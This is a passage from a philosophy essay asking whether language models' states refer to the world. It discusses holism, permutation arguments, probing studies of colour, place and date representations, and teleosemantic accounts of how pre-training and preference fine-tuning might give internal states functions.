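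This is a good answer to the charge that any change to a language changes everything, but it is less complete when applied to different systems. Stein's two "know" vectors share an English label, and their neighbours share labels too. If two systems have no words in common, we first have to work out which states correspond. The translation studies that Piantadosi and Hill cite suggest that we can sometimes do this from structure alone. But matching two systems with each other doesn't connect either of them to the world.

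### Are meanings built from parts?

Sparse autoencoders, which break activations into directions that people can often label, suggest a rival to holism. Perhaps the model's representation of "king" is a combination of features such as *masculine*, *royal* and *leader*, and its position relative to "queen" is only a result of those features. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, calls this the feature composition view. It would also explain how a model handles context. In "Edith got a toy lion for her birthday", for example, the model might remove *ferocious* from its representation of "lion" and add *cuddly*.

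Grindrod argues that being able to rebuild an activation from features doesn't make the features parts of its meaning. If we printed every English word on its own sheet of paper and cut each sheet into ten columns, we could recombine some columns to make other words, but a column wouldn't be part of what a word means. The features researchers find don't look much like basic meanings either. When one small model processed "growing" in a sentence from *Moby-Dick*, the main features were for forms of "grow", words ending in "-ing", words that predict "me" or "myself", and verbs to do with the body. The first alone supplies nearly all of the word's meaning. A random sample of features from Google's Gemma 2 included ones for salt, air conditioning systems and pilot credentials. Larger autoencoders can produce features that are even less basic, because they may replace separate features for "blue"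 and "square" with a single one for blue squares.

Grindrod responds by keeping the holistic network and adding the features as nodes alongside the words, since features with similar meanings also lie close together. But the space is continuous, so there is always another direction between any two features, and the network would need infinitely many nodes. Grindrod replies that we wouldn't expect to find a meaning halfway between salt and air conditioning. That is probably true of human meanings, but it is weak evidence about what a model can represent. Grindrod has a good case against treating current features as the atoms of meaning, but the case for holism is weaker, because finding similar features close together doesn't show that their closeness gives them their content.

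### Rules for "and" without sentences

Hattiangadi and Schoubye think conceptual roles can't produce content where there was none. They grant that a model may follow the rules for "and" perfectly. But an electrical AND-gate has the same pattern, since its output is on only when both of its inputs are on, and on and off needn't stand for true and false. So Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that a symbol that follows these rules means "and" only if the items it joins already express something that can be true or false, and they think a model's sentences don't.

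The gate is even less specific than they suggest. It computes "and" if we read "on" as true, but "or" if we read "on" as false, because in the second case its output is false only when both inputs are false. A defender of conceptual roles can reply that a gate is too small an example. In a whole system, some states lead to assertions and actions, which could show which states the system treats as true, and all the states could get their content together rather than one by one. This reply is reasonable for truth and falsity, but a similar problem arises for reference in a system of any size.

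### Three cities

Suppose that a language has three names and one relation, "is north of". An interpretation *I* assigns a city to each name, and assigns to the relation the set of all pairs in which the first city is north of the second. Now take a permutation *p*, a reshuffling of the cities that sends each to exactly one city and no two to the same one. Here *p* sends Paris to Lyon, Lyon to Marseille and Marseille to Paris. We can use it to define a new interpretation *J*:

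*J*(name) = *p*(*I*(name)),

*J*(relation) = {(*p*(*a*), *p*(*b*)) : (*a*, *b*) is in *I*(relation)}.

| Expression | Under *I* | Under *J* |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | Paris | Lyon |
| "Lyon" | Lyon | Marseille |
| "Marseille" | Marseille | Paris |
| "is north of" | (Paris, Lyon), (Paris, Marseille), (Lyon, Marseille) | (Lyon, Marseille), (Lyon, Paris), (Marseille, Paris) |

"Paris is north of Lyon" is true under *I* because the pair (Paris, Lyon) is in the relation's set. Under *J* the two names refer to Lyon and Marseille, and that pair is in the new set, so the sentence is still true. "Marseille is north of Paris" is false under both. The same holds for any names, any relation and any permutation, because *p* never maps two things to the same thing, so (*p*(*a*), *p*(*b*)) is in the new set exactly when (*a*, *b*) is in the old one. Sentences built with "not", "and" and "or" keep their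 truth values because their parts do. So do sentences about every city or some city, because *p* only rearranges the same cities.

Every inference that preserved truth under *I* therefore still preserves it under *J*. If only a model's relations among sentences gave "Paris" its reference, nothing would make it refer to Paris rather than Lyon. The same goes for relations among internal states. Williams (2008), in *The price of inscrutability*, proves the result for much richer languages, and shows that the reinterpretation preserves the contents of whole sentences as well as their truth values. Putnam used a version in which "cat" might apply to cherries. According to PhilPapers' *the model theoretic argument*, Putnam did not believe that reference was really so indeterminate, and meant the absurd result to count against a realist view of the world.

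The objects don't have to be cities, because any collection with enough members can have any structure if we may define the relations as we please. The mathematician Max Newman made this point in a review of a 1927 book by Bertrand Russell, who had argued that what we know about the physical world is its structure. For example, take an apple, a pear and a plum, and define a relation that holds from the apple to the pear, from the apple to the plum and from the pear to the plum. The three fruits now have the same structure as the cities.

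Lutz (2017), in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!*, distinguishes two readings of this objection. On the first, Russell's view is only that there are some relations with a certain structure, so our knowledge amounts to how many things there are. On the second, we know how the relations are structured but not which objects stand in them, and this knowledge is far from trivial. The second reading does little to help a theory of reference, though, because such a theory has to explain which objects a system's states are about.

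### Content without reference

A defender of conceptual roles can accept all this and say that content is internal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* (2002) defines narrow content as content that doesn't depend on an individual's environment, and notes that philosophers disagree about whether there is any. Rapaport argues in *Holism, Conceptual-Role Semantics, and Syntactic Semantics* that narrow content is the right kind for explaining how a computer could understand language from its own point of view. Narrow content could explain what speakers on Earth and Twin Earth share, but it can't by itself explain why a chatbot's claim about Paris is false, since that depends on which city the claim is about.

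Donald Davidson accepted that there is no fact about what individual words refer to, as long as whole sentences have the right truth conditions. Williams objects that a version of the argument for this view also allows a word's reference to change from moment to moment. Suppose someone reasons that Paris is north of Lyon and Lyon is north of Marseille, so Paris is north of Marseille. The reasoning is good only if "Lyon" refers to the same city both times.

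Arai and Tsugawa start from social norms instead of reference, applying Robert Brandom's inferentialism to language models. For Brandom, meaning comes from how speakers' claims commit and entitle them to other claims. For example, someone who calls an animal a vixen is committed to its being a mammal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* contrasts views that explain meaning through norms with naturalistic ones such as Block's and Harman's. Arai and Tsugawa think inferentialism suits language models because it doesn't require them to have minds, and because human feedback in training links models to people's norms. They propose that truth for a model is a kind of consensus.

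The permutation argument doesn't refute this view, because the view doesn't derive reference from inferences. But consensus is a poor substitute for truth. If Luke's mistake about Peano had spread to everyone who wrote or rated a model's text, the model's claim that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete would match the consensus and still be false. It is also doubtful that feedback gives a model its own commitments, because, as Leighton argued, being sensitive to norms is different from being responsible to them.

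### Adding something from outside

Most supporters of conceptual roles who care about reference also appeal to something outside the system. Block explains that in a two-factor theory, an internal role supplies one part of meaning and an external factor, such as a causal history, supplies reference. "Superman flies" and "Clark Kent flies" have the same external factor but different roles, whereas "water" has the same role on Earth and Twin Earth but different external factors. Fodor and Lepore asked what keeps the two factors matched, and why no sentence could have the role of "Water is greenish" but be true only if 3 is a prime number. Block answers that anyone who believes in both roles and truth conditions faces that question, whether or not they count both as parts of meaning.

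Harman's version has only one factor, because it counts relations to the world as part of the role. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) similarly holds that even inferentialism has to ground meanings in some interaction with the world. A text-only model interacts with the world only through its text and the people who use it, while a system that also takes in images and operates software has a role that includes more relations to the world.

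Putnam objected that adding a causal theory only adds more sentences, and that a permutation can reinterpret the word "causes" too. This objection fails if causation itself fixes reference, because reinterpreting our word for it wouldn't change what caused what. Relations among a language model's internal states can help explain how it uses "Paris", but the connection with the city has to come from something like inherited reference or the effects of training.

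David Lewis proposed that, other things being equal, the right interpretation assigns words the more natural properties and relations. This excludes the *J* in the table, which gives "is north of" a gerrymandered set of pairs. Williams points out that Lewis must then explain, without relying on meaning, what makes a property natural, and must also say how to weigh naturalness against fit with the sentences.

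Naturalness doesn't always help, either. If *p* swaps Paris and Marseille and leaves Lyon alone, "is north of" is assigned exactly the pairs that normally belong to "is south of", an equally natural relation. Adding more words would rule out many such reversals, since few maps look the same upside down once they include populations, rivers and coasts. But this works only if the added words already stand for those features, or if there is some independent reason to prefer the interpretation on which they do.

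## Does it matter that a model's internal structure mirrors the world?

How a system uses its internal structure could give an independent reason to prefer one interpretation of its states. A street map helps people find their way because distances on the paper match distances in the town, and someone using a map of a different town will get lost. According to structural correspondence theories, some internal states represent things partly because relations among the states mirror relations among the things. These theories are relevant to language models because researchers have found patterns in models' activations that mirror relations among colours, places and dates.

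### Place cells

A structural correspondence is a relation-preserving map. Suppose that a relation *R* holds among some internal states and a relation *S* holds among some things outside the system. A mapping *f*, which assigns one of the things to each state, is an exact structural correspondence if, for any states *a* and *b*,

*R*(*a*, *b*) holds exactly when *S*(*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)) holds.

Real cases fit only approximately. *R* and *S* can also be quite different relations, as long as they have the same pattern.

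The standard example is the rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in navigation. It contains place cells, each of which is most active when the rat is in a particular location. If we map each cell to its location, cells with strong excitatory connections to each other correspond to adjacent places. Here *R* is connection and *S* is distance. Iwan Williams's *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes models of route planning in which the network runs "offline" and uses these connections to find the shortest way to a goal.

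Almost any structure will match almost any other if we can choose the relations freely, so supporters rarely claim that a correspondence is enough for representation. They usually add that the system must exploit the correspondence. Williams, drawing on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, divides this requirement into two questions.

One question is whether the system's processing responds to the internal relation. Williams calls this responsiveness causal sensitivity. Suppose someone's neurons differ slightly in colour, and the differences in hue happen to match a relation among things nearby. The hues wouldn't represent that relation, because nothing in the brain responds to a neuron's hue.

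The other condition is success relevance, which means that the match helps explain why the system succeeds at some task. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain could by chance match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the frog's brain responds to the distances between its own patterns, the match with the asteroids doesn't explain how the frog catches flies. Place cells plausibly meet both conditions. The rat's planning depends on the connections between cells, and if those connections matched the layout of its surroundings less well, the rat would choose worse routes.

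### Colours

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tested whether models trained on text mirror how colours look to people. They used a dataset in which 51 people had named each of 330 colour samples. For each of the 18 most common names, they averaged the positions of its samples in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which distances reflect how different colours look. They then put each name into 366 simple sentences about objects, such as skirts and fans, and averaged the name's activations in BERT and two similar models.

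This gave them two measures of how similar any two colours are, one from the model and one from CIELAB. To compare the measures, they used a statistic called Kendall's τ:

τ = (agreements − disagreements) / (total comparisons).

Each comparison checks whether the model and CIELAB agree on which of two pairs of colours is more alike. A score of 1 means they always agree, and a score of 0 means they agree as often as they disagree. BERT's best layer scored 0.24, a modest correspondence. It disappeared when the experimenters shuffled the colours, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

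However, fixed word embeddings from fastText, a program similar to Word2vec, scored 0.23. On a second test, which used a linear map to predict CIELAB positions, BERT did somewhat better than fastText, scoring 0.76 against 0.72. Much of the correspondence can therefore be found without a transformer. Abdou and colleagues also found a poorer match for colour words that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death". We would expect this if the match comes from how people use the words.

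### Places and dates

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a literal map of the world inside existing Llama-2 and Pythia models, which they did not train further. Their data included the names of 39,585 places, such as Los Angeles and the Caspian Sea, and of 37,539 historical figures. They ran each name through a model, recorded the activation at its last token, and trained a linear probe to predict the place's latitude and longitude or the person's year of death from that activation.

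They scored the probes on names they had held back, using

*R*² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average).

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. For the largest Llama-2 model, the score was 0.911 for places around the world and 0.835 for years of death, but only 0.359 for places within New York City, many of which are obscure. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that the clear organisation found in these results suggests the model's representations go beyond statistical associations.

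The map could come from the probe, though, and not from the model. If a model represented only which country each place is in, and not where the countries are, a probe could still learn the average coordinates of each country and put every place at the centre of the right one. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with one country left out and then tested them on that country. They measured how often the probe's prediction for some other place was closer to a target's true location than its prediction for the target. This error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was left out, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. The probes tended to get the direction of the missing country right but not its exact position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself had learned the spatial features, because it might instead have learned about groups of places that don't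 follow national borders.

In "Language Models Represent Space and Time", Gurnee and Tegmark found individual neurons whose activity varied with place or date. When they fixed one such neuron at different values in a small Llama-2 model, the model changed its prediction of the decade in which a famous song, film or book appeared. This is evidence of causal sensitivity, since later processing responds to differences in the neuron's activity. It doesn't show whether the model does well because those differences match dates or because they match how people write about different periods.

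### From countries to capitals

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, studied a relation that a model uses in its computation. They gave GPT2-Medium, which has 24 layers, a question and answer about one country's capital, then asked for the capital of Poland. They followed the calculation by applying the model's final output step after each layer. The top word was "Poland" up to layer 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19 on. Layer 19 caused the change by adding a vector to the activation.

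They then tested whether this vector worked for other countries. They gave the model nonsense such as "table mug free China", repeated several times, with no hint that capitals were relevant. In layers 18 to 23, they replaced the output of the feedforward network (the part of a layer that processes one token's vector at a time) with the vector from the Polish example. The model now favoured "Beijing". Across a dataset of 248 countries and territories, the intervention raised the correct capital from about the 10th most likely word to about the 3rd on average.

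The correct capital ranked first in only 21.3% of cases, and the intervention had no real effect in about 37%. Sometimes the model chose the wrong city, such as Vienna for Armenia. Merullo and colleagues suspect that the model had learned only weak associations for countries rarely mentioned in its training text. The effect on capitals was also weaker in GPT-J, a larger model. And when the prompt already contained the answer, GPT2-Medium seemed to copy it without going through this step. So the vector is only part of how the model finds capitals.

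Even so, this is better evidence of causal sensitivity than a probe can provide. If adding one vector takes "Poland" towards "Warsaw" and "China" towards "Beijing", the later layers must respond to something the two steps have in common. Williams speculates that a model might calculate the step from "France" to "Paris" and then apply it to "Poland". Merullo and colleagues didn't show that, and Williams thinks researchers need to check sensitivity separately for each relation they find.

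Later experiments support the basic finding but also show how much it depends on words. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that GPT-J recommended Florence when given a sentence about travelling to Italy, but recommended Rome after the experimenters added a country-to-capital vector. *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* (2025) tested arithmetic on similar pairs, both as single words and in short phrases such as "She travelled to Athens". For common countries and their capitals, the arithmetic worked slightly better with the words alone.

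### What word statistics can do

A rival explanation for all these results is that the activations may mirror the statistics of words, which in turn mirror the world. If only the match with the statistics explains the model's success, the match with the world is a side effect. Researchers already knew that simple word vectors contain the relation between countries and their capitals. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013) gives "Paris − France + Italy = Rome" as an example.

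Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested the rival explanation on Gurnee and Tegmark's places and historical figures. Barenholtz replaced the model's activations with the average of fixed vectors for the words in each name, so no network processed the name. On about 7,000 held-out names in each dataset, *R*² was between 0.50 and 0.59 for coordinates and between 0.42 and 0.57 for years of death.

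The Llama-2 models did much better, scoring about 0.9 on coordinates. But averaging the vectors for the words in a name can't distinguish two people or places that share it. Barenholtz therefore also tried fixed vectors for individual Wikipedia articles, which a program learns from the text around links to each article and from the links between articles. For the names that had them, these vectors matched a Pythia model on coordinates and the smallest Llama-2 model on years of death.

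The language models' remaining lead over the fixed vectors came mostly from assigning places to the right country and people to the right century. Within a country or century, neither ordered places or people very well. A good map or timeline would also get that order right, so comparing the models to a map was somewhat generous. Barenholtz doesn't show that language models have no representation of space, and the study doesn't address experiments that change activations. But it shows that we can't infer such a representation just because a probe can read off coordinates.

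Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain how word statistics could produce these shapes. They start from the observation that how often two months appear together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. In symbols,

*P*(*i*, *j*) = *P*(*i*) *P*(*j*) *C*(*d*(*i*, *j*)),

where *P*(*i*, *j*) is the probability that words *i* and *j* occur close together, *P*(*i*) and *P*(*j*) are their separate probabilities, and *C* depends only on the distance *d* between the months. They prove that a simple word embedding model trained on text like this will arrange the months in a loop. Keeping only the two largest components, the vector for month number *m* is

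*w*(*m*) = *A* (cos(2π*m*/12), sin(2π*m*/12)),

where *A* is a constant. For months *m* and *n*, this gives

*w*(*m*) · *w*(*n*) = *A*² cos(2π(*m* − *n*)/12).

Neighbouring months, including December and January, therefore have a similarity of 0.87*A*². Months half a year apart have a similarity of −*A*². For years of history, which don't repeat, similar mathematics predicts a rippled curve instead of a loop. Karkada and colleagues found that the predicted shapes closely matched both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and activations in a language model.

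They also removed every sentence that mentions two months together. The loop survived in embeddings of moderate size, because the time of year affects how often many other words appear with each month. So the seasons help explain the shape of the statistics, which in turn helps explain the shape inside the model. The match with the calendar is therefore very different from the frog's match with the asteroids. But this doesn't settle whether the model succeeds because its states match the calendar or because they match the text.

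### An experiment to separate them

Williams proposes changing the two correspondences independently. Researchers would adjust the activations at some layer to fit the real world more closely, separately adjust them to fit word statistics more closely, and compare the effects on performance. The test works only where the two structures differ. For example, "Australia" probably appears more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", its capital, and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". If the model performed better when its activations were closer to the real pattern of capitals, that would favour the view that it exploits a correspondence with the world. The result also depends on what counts as better performance, and therefore on the model's task, which the next section discusses.

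Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, carried out part of this experiment. They asked GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion weights, which country various cities are in. While it processed each city's name, they used a probe to move the activation towards or away from the city's true coordinates. Moving it closer improved accuracy by only 0.18 percentage points, while moving it away reduced accuracy to nearly zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that the improvement was small because the model was already close to the best it could do.

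That is possible, but the large drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because such a big change might also have damaged other information in the activation. Chen and colleagues got a more specific result with a separate classifier, which they had trained to name a city's country from the model's last layer. When they moved the activation for Tokyo towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires, the classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan and China fell, although not by enough to change its answer. We would expect this if the coordinates matter. But cities in South America also share a vocabulary, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether moving the activation to fit word statistics would have the same effect.

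Another problem with Williams's proposal is that "word statistics" can mean different things. The proposed experiment could rule out the idea that a model relies on simple counts of which words appear together. But if the rival explanation can appeal to every pattern in the text, such as "Canberra" usually following "The capital of Australia is", then the text and the world have nearly the same structure. Researchers could then tell which of the two a model mirrors only where most writers are wrong, or where the facts have changed since they wrote.

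### Can world models ground reference?

In *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, a paper for the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), Søgaard argues for the much bolder conclusion that a language model's internal world model can itself ground reference. He uses "world model" to mean a broad network of concepts with relations that people can recognise, such as distance in time or being a kind of something.

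Søgaard's main evidence is that researchers can align a language model's vectors with independently produced representations, often using few or no matched examples. They have done this with models of other languages, image models, databases of facts and recordings of brain activity. He reasons that if language models had learned only how words relate to each other, researchers couldn't have extracted bilingual dictionaries from them without any translated examples.

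This argument is inconclusive, because speakers of two languages live in the same world and write about similar things, which could make the relations among their words similar enough to align. Alignment with image models is better evidence, because images aren't text. But it only connects one representation with another, as does linking the word "horse" to a stored image of a horse. Søgaard partly accepts this and claims only what he calls weak referential semantics, which is reference to things as some other representation presents them, not to the world as it is in itself.

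He also replies to the worry that structural correspondences are easy to find. In a language model, he says, the relevant relation is the cosine of the angle between vectors, which we can't redefine to suit ourselves. This is a good answer to the most trivial correspondences, but it fixes only the model's side. The cosines could still match distances between cities, or how often people write about the cities together.

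Søgaard thinks language models meet Shea's condition too. He cites Merullo and colleagues as evidence that models use relations between vectors to draw inferences. He also cites studies in which models performed better the more closely their structure matched that of a database or a model for another language. But better training could improve a model's match with word statistics, its match with the world and its performance at once. We would need something like Williams's experiment to find out which match explains the performance.

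Williams is more guarded, concluding that having only text doesn't prevent a model from exploiting correspondences with the world, but that further experiments are needed to tell whether any model does. That seems right, given the evidence he and Søgaard discuss. Barenholtz's results give more reason for caution about places and dates, since they show how much word associations can account for.

Søgaard has a stronger argument against theories that appeal only to a word's history. He imagines two models that learn from the same text and both complete "Benny slams the" with "door". One relies on the connection between "slam" and "door", the other on an accidental connection between "Benny" and "door". Their words have the same history, but only the first model seems to have learned something about slamming. Internal structure therefore matters to what a model understands, even if it doesn't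 determine what the model's words refer to.

His final view combines internal structure with external causes. He suggests that world models are a natural way to fix what colour words refer to, while chains of communication are more natural for proper names. On this view, a language model doesn't need an internal map of cities for "Paris" to refer to Paris, because the name's history can fix the reference. The map could help explain how the model answers questions about where Paris is.

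## Does training give internal states the job of tracking the world?

The result of Williams's proposed experiment depends on what counts as good performance, and therefore on what the model's states are for. According to teleosemantics, a family of theories that philosophers developed for animals, a state represents what it has the function of tracking. Coelho Mollo and Millière use these theories to argue that training can give a language model's states functions that involve the world as well as words.

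### Where functions come from

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function. According to the etiological theory of functions, which most teleosemanticists accept, pumping is the function because it helped an animal's ancestors survive and reproduce, and so helps explain why the animal has a heart. A part can have a function that it fails to perform. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a damaged pineal gland, which still has the function of secreting melatonin even if it can't secrete any.

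Teleosemantics explains error as a failure of function. If a state has the function of occurring when prey is nearby, it misrepresents when something else triggers it, much as a damaged gland malfunctions. The state's history determines its function, so the state can be wrong even if nobody interprets it.

Functions can change. The ancestors of penguins flew with their forelimbs, but a penguin's flippers no longer have that function, so some philosophers hold that only recent selection determines a trait's function. Many also allow that learning can create functions, because it keeps some dispositions and discards others depending on their results. This matters for neural networks, which acquire their dispositions through training.

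### What does the frog's state represent?

Fred Dretske proposed that a state indicates a condition if, in suitable circumstances, the state never occurs without it. A state can't indicate something that isn't there, but it can have the function of indicating something and fail to do so. Dretske saw that it can be unclear what a state has the function of indicating, as with certain ocean bacteria that need to avoid oxygen. Tiny magnets inside them point to magnetic north, which leads them down into sediment with little oxygen. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria may swim up to their deaths. Their magnets may have misrepresented where that sediment was, or they may have correctly represented the local magnetic field, since they help the bacteria find the sediment only by responding to the field.

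Dretske's solution was to require that a creature be able to learn new ways of detecting the distant condition. If there is no fixed list of cues, the state can't just mean that one of the cues on the list is present. Whether this works is controversial, and Dretske later dropped learning as a general requirement.

Frogs raise a similar problem. A frog snaps at small, dark, moving things, which are often flies. Ruth Millikan asks how the rest of the animal uses the state that makes it snap. The tongue mechanism helped the frog's ancestors survive only when the state coincided with food, so for Millikan the state means that there is frog food at that place and time. Karen Neander asks what the frog's visual system responds to. It has never been able to detect nutritional value, so evolution can't have favoured it for doing so. On her theory, the state means that something small, dark and moving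 is there. The state doesn't represent the light reaching the frog's eye, because the visual system responds to light as a means of responding to the object.

These theories differ on what counts as an error. A frog that snaps at a pellet misrepresents it on Millikan's theory but not on Neander's. Neander's theory still allows for misrepresentation, as when a frog with brain damage tries to eat an experimenter's hand. Nicholas Shea looks for whatever explains why a behaviour became stable. As Williams describes this approach, frogs kept snapping at small dark things because those things tended to be flies, or nutritious, so a frog that catches something else has failed.

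*Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* describes a consensus that nobody has convincingly solved this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more optimistic assessment, since the leading theories each give a definite answer. But their answers differ, so a claim about what a model's states represent may depend on which theory we choose.

### Words, beliefs or the world?

Text links a language model to the world, as the magnetic field links the bacteria to the sediment. If an internal state helps a model answer questions about the capital of Poland, its function could be to track which words tend to follow which, what people believe about Poland, or Poland itself. Williams cites the philosopher Patrick Butlin among those who have discussed whether models represent only "shallow" linguistic contents. The same problem arose for SmartCredit, whose training rewarded agreement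 with human assessors.

Williams uses an example to distinguish predicting words from tracking the world. Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but few people hear about it at first and nobody retrains the model. "Warsaw" is still the most likely way for people to complete "The capital city of Poland is", so it is a good prediction even though it is now the wrong answer.

At that point "Warsaw" also matches what most people believe. We can separate beliefs from word patterns by continuing the story until everyone has heard the news but most existing text was written before it. The table shows whether "Warsaw" is correct by each standard.

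| | Word patterns | Human beliefs | The world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few people have heard about the move | Correct | Correct | Incorrect |
| Everyone has heard, but most text is old | Correct | Incorrect | Incorrect |

The example distinguishes the three standards but doesn't show which one applies, so Williams looks to the model's training. Following Shea, he counts an outcome as successful if outcomes of that kind reinforced the behaviour in the past. In pre-training, a model does better by predicting a falsehood if the text contains one. In later training with human feedback, people may rate answers for helpfulness and honesty, and an answer can be rated lower because it is false. Williams concludes that a model with only pre-training has the task of producing probable text, while one that has also learned from human feedback can have the task of giving true answers.

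On Williams's view, a model's training affects how researchers should measure success. When Chen and colleagues moved GPT-Neo's activations towards or away from a city's true coordinates, they checked whether its answers were true. But GPT-Neo had only been pre-trained, so on this view they should have measured how probable its answers were as text.

However, a model's overall task doesn't determine what each of its states represents. Williams points out that a model could represent the real capitals as a step towards predicting text. If the text so far seemed to come from someone who knew little geography, the model might start from the real capital and then switch to a wrong answer.

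### Rewarding accurate answers

Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions for a state to refer to something in the world. First, the state must carry information about the thing because of a causal connection, and the system must use that information. Second, selection or learning must have given the state the function of carrying that information.

They think language models meet the first condition indirectly, because people's dealings with the world shape what they write. Williams sees a significant hurdle: people often write about things that are absent, past or fictional, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is near the writer. This is a good objection if the information has to be about the writer's surroundings, but it is weaker for general facts, such as that coconuts grow on palms, which shape what people write wherever they are.

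For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument is about post-training, and they illustrate it with a simplified case. A model has finished pre-training and learned to follow instructions. Judges then compare pairs of its responses and choose the one with more truth and fewer falsehoods. A method called direct preference optimisation uses these choices to adjust the model's weights. For each pair, it tries to reduce

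*L* = −log σ(β[log(*P*(better) / *P*₀(better)) − log(*P*(worse) / *P*₀(worse))]).

*P* is the probability the model now gives a response, and *P*₀ is the probability it gave that response before this stage of training. The function σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model must stay to its original behaviour.

Suppose the question is about the capital of Australia and the judge prefers "Canberra" to "Sydney". Before training, both ratios are 1, so *L* is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If training then doubles the probability of "Canberra" and halves that of "Sydney", the expression in square brackets becomes log 4. With β = 1, *L* falls to −log 0.8, or about 0.22.

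Over many comparisons, this process strengthens internal states that help the model favour true answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that these states acquire the function of carrying information about the relevant facts, because training kept them for doing so. The states can have this function even if the model isn't very accurate. When it invents facts, its states misrepresent the world, as the frog's do on Millikan's theory when it snaps at a pellet. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that training for helpfulness and harmlessness also involves the world, because whether advice helps or harms someone depends on more than its wording.

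But the formula has no term for truth and depends only on which response the judge preferred. If the judge had wrongly preferred "Sydney", the same calculation would have made "Sydney" more likely. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, concludes that fine-tuning redirects a model's representations towards the beliefs people express in text and in their judgements of outputs. Arai and Tsugawa similarly hold that language models have access to truths about the world only through the people who supply their data and feedback, and that these people can easily distort those truths.

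A comparison with the frog supports this conclusion. Millikan thinks the frog's state represents food because small dark things that weren't food never fed a frog. In the simplified case, training rewards answers that match the judge's beliefs, even when those beliefs are wrong. A false answer that the judge believes earns the same reward as a true one, and a true answer that the judge disbelieves loses.

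Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that people often make different mistakes, but when they are right they tend to agree because of the facts. A state that tracks the facts would then satisfy more judges than one that tracks any particular person's errors. This reply works when judges err independently or check reliable sources, but not when nearly everyone makes the same mistake. The case that preference tuning gives states content about the world is therefore strongest on subjects that judges know well.

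The ICML paper also argues that a system can be competent about the world, at least in understanding it, without having states directed at it. This would make the conclusion about beliefs less damaging to models. It also fits the idea that words can inherit their reference, which would let "Warsaw" in a model's answer refer to the city even if the function of the state behind it were to track what people believe.

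### Is fine-tuning too small a change?

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, objects that it would be odd if fine-tuning, a "relatively marginal procedure", made the difference between having content and having none. Models are impressive mainly because of pre-training, and fine-tuning only improves their performance on particular tasks. Grindrod thinks it makes more sense to ask whether a model uses words that already have meanings in a public language.

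Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that how impressive a system is doesn't determine whether its states have content. Many simple organisms have states with content, and a complicated system could produce impressive outputs without having any such states. Fine-tuning adds a standard of correctness that involves the world, and it can do this even if it barely improves the outputs.

The reply is convincing but limited, because a small change could still matter. Penguin flippers evolved from wings, and most of their anatomy is far older than swimming, but recent selection has still given them a new function. A state that formed because it helped predict text could likewise acquire a new function if later training kept it because it helped produce true answers.

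It's less clear whether states that fine-tuning leaves unchanged are about anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière limit their argument to subjects on which tuning emphasised accuracy. Unless pre-training can also create the right functions, a model's state for Warsaw might be about the world while its state for a village that no judge ever asked about might not be, even if the two work in the same way. Their theory also implies that a model with identical weights but no training history would represent nothing, a consequence the next section examines.

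### Predicting text from its causes

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pre-training alone is sometimes enough. There are many more possible descriptions of situations than there are situations. A model could memorise the descriptions, or represent the hidden conditions behind them and use those representations to predict what comes next.

Suppose people express each of 100 facts in the same 1,000 wordings. A model that memorised every sentence would have to store 100,000 sentences. One that represented the facts and the wordings separate from each other would need only 1,100 items and a way of combining them, and it could also handle combinations it hadn't seen. Since a network has a limited number of weights, training should tend to favour the second method.

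The mathematics of data compression supports part of this argument. With an ideal code based on a model's predictions, the number of bits needed to store a text is

−Σ log₂ *P*(token *i* | all earlier tokens).

A token that the model gives a probability of 1/8 takes three bits to encode, and one it gives a probability of 1/2 takes one bit. Reducing the model's prediction errors therefore means finding a shorter code for the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that when something structured produced the text, the most efficient code will reflect that structure. Their main example is Othello-GPT, whose "mine" and "yours" directions help it predict legal moves. They don't expect the argument to work everywhere, because a game has fixed pieces and strict rules, and most writing is much messier.

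Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a model has the immediate function of predicting text, but argue that some of its states can also have functions that involve the world. One objection is that tracking the world is at best a means of predicting tokens. But for a frog, detecting prey is only a means to surviving and reproducing, and we don't conclude that the frog's visual state represents reproduction.

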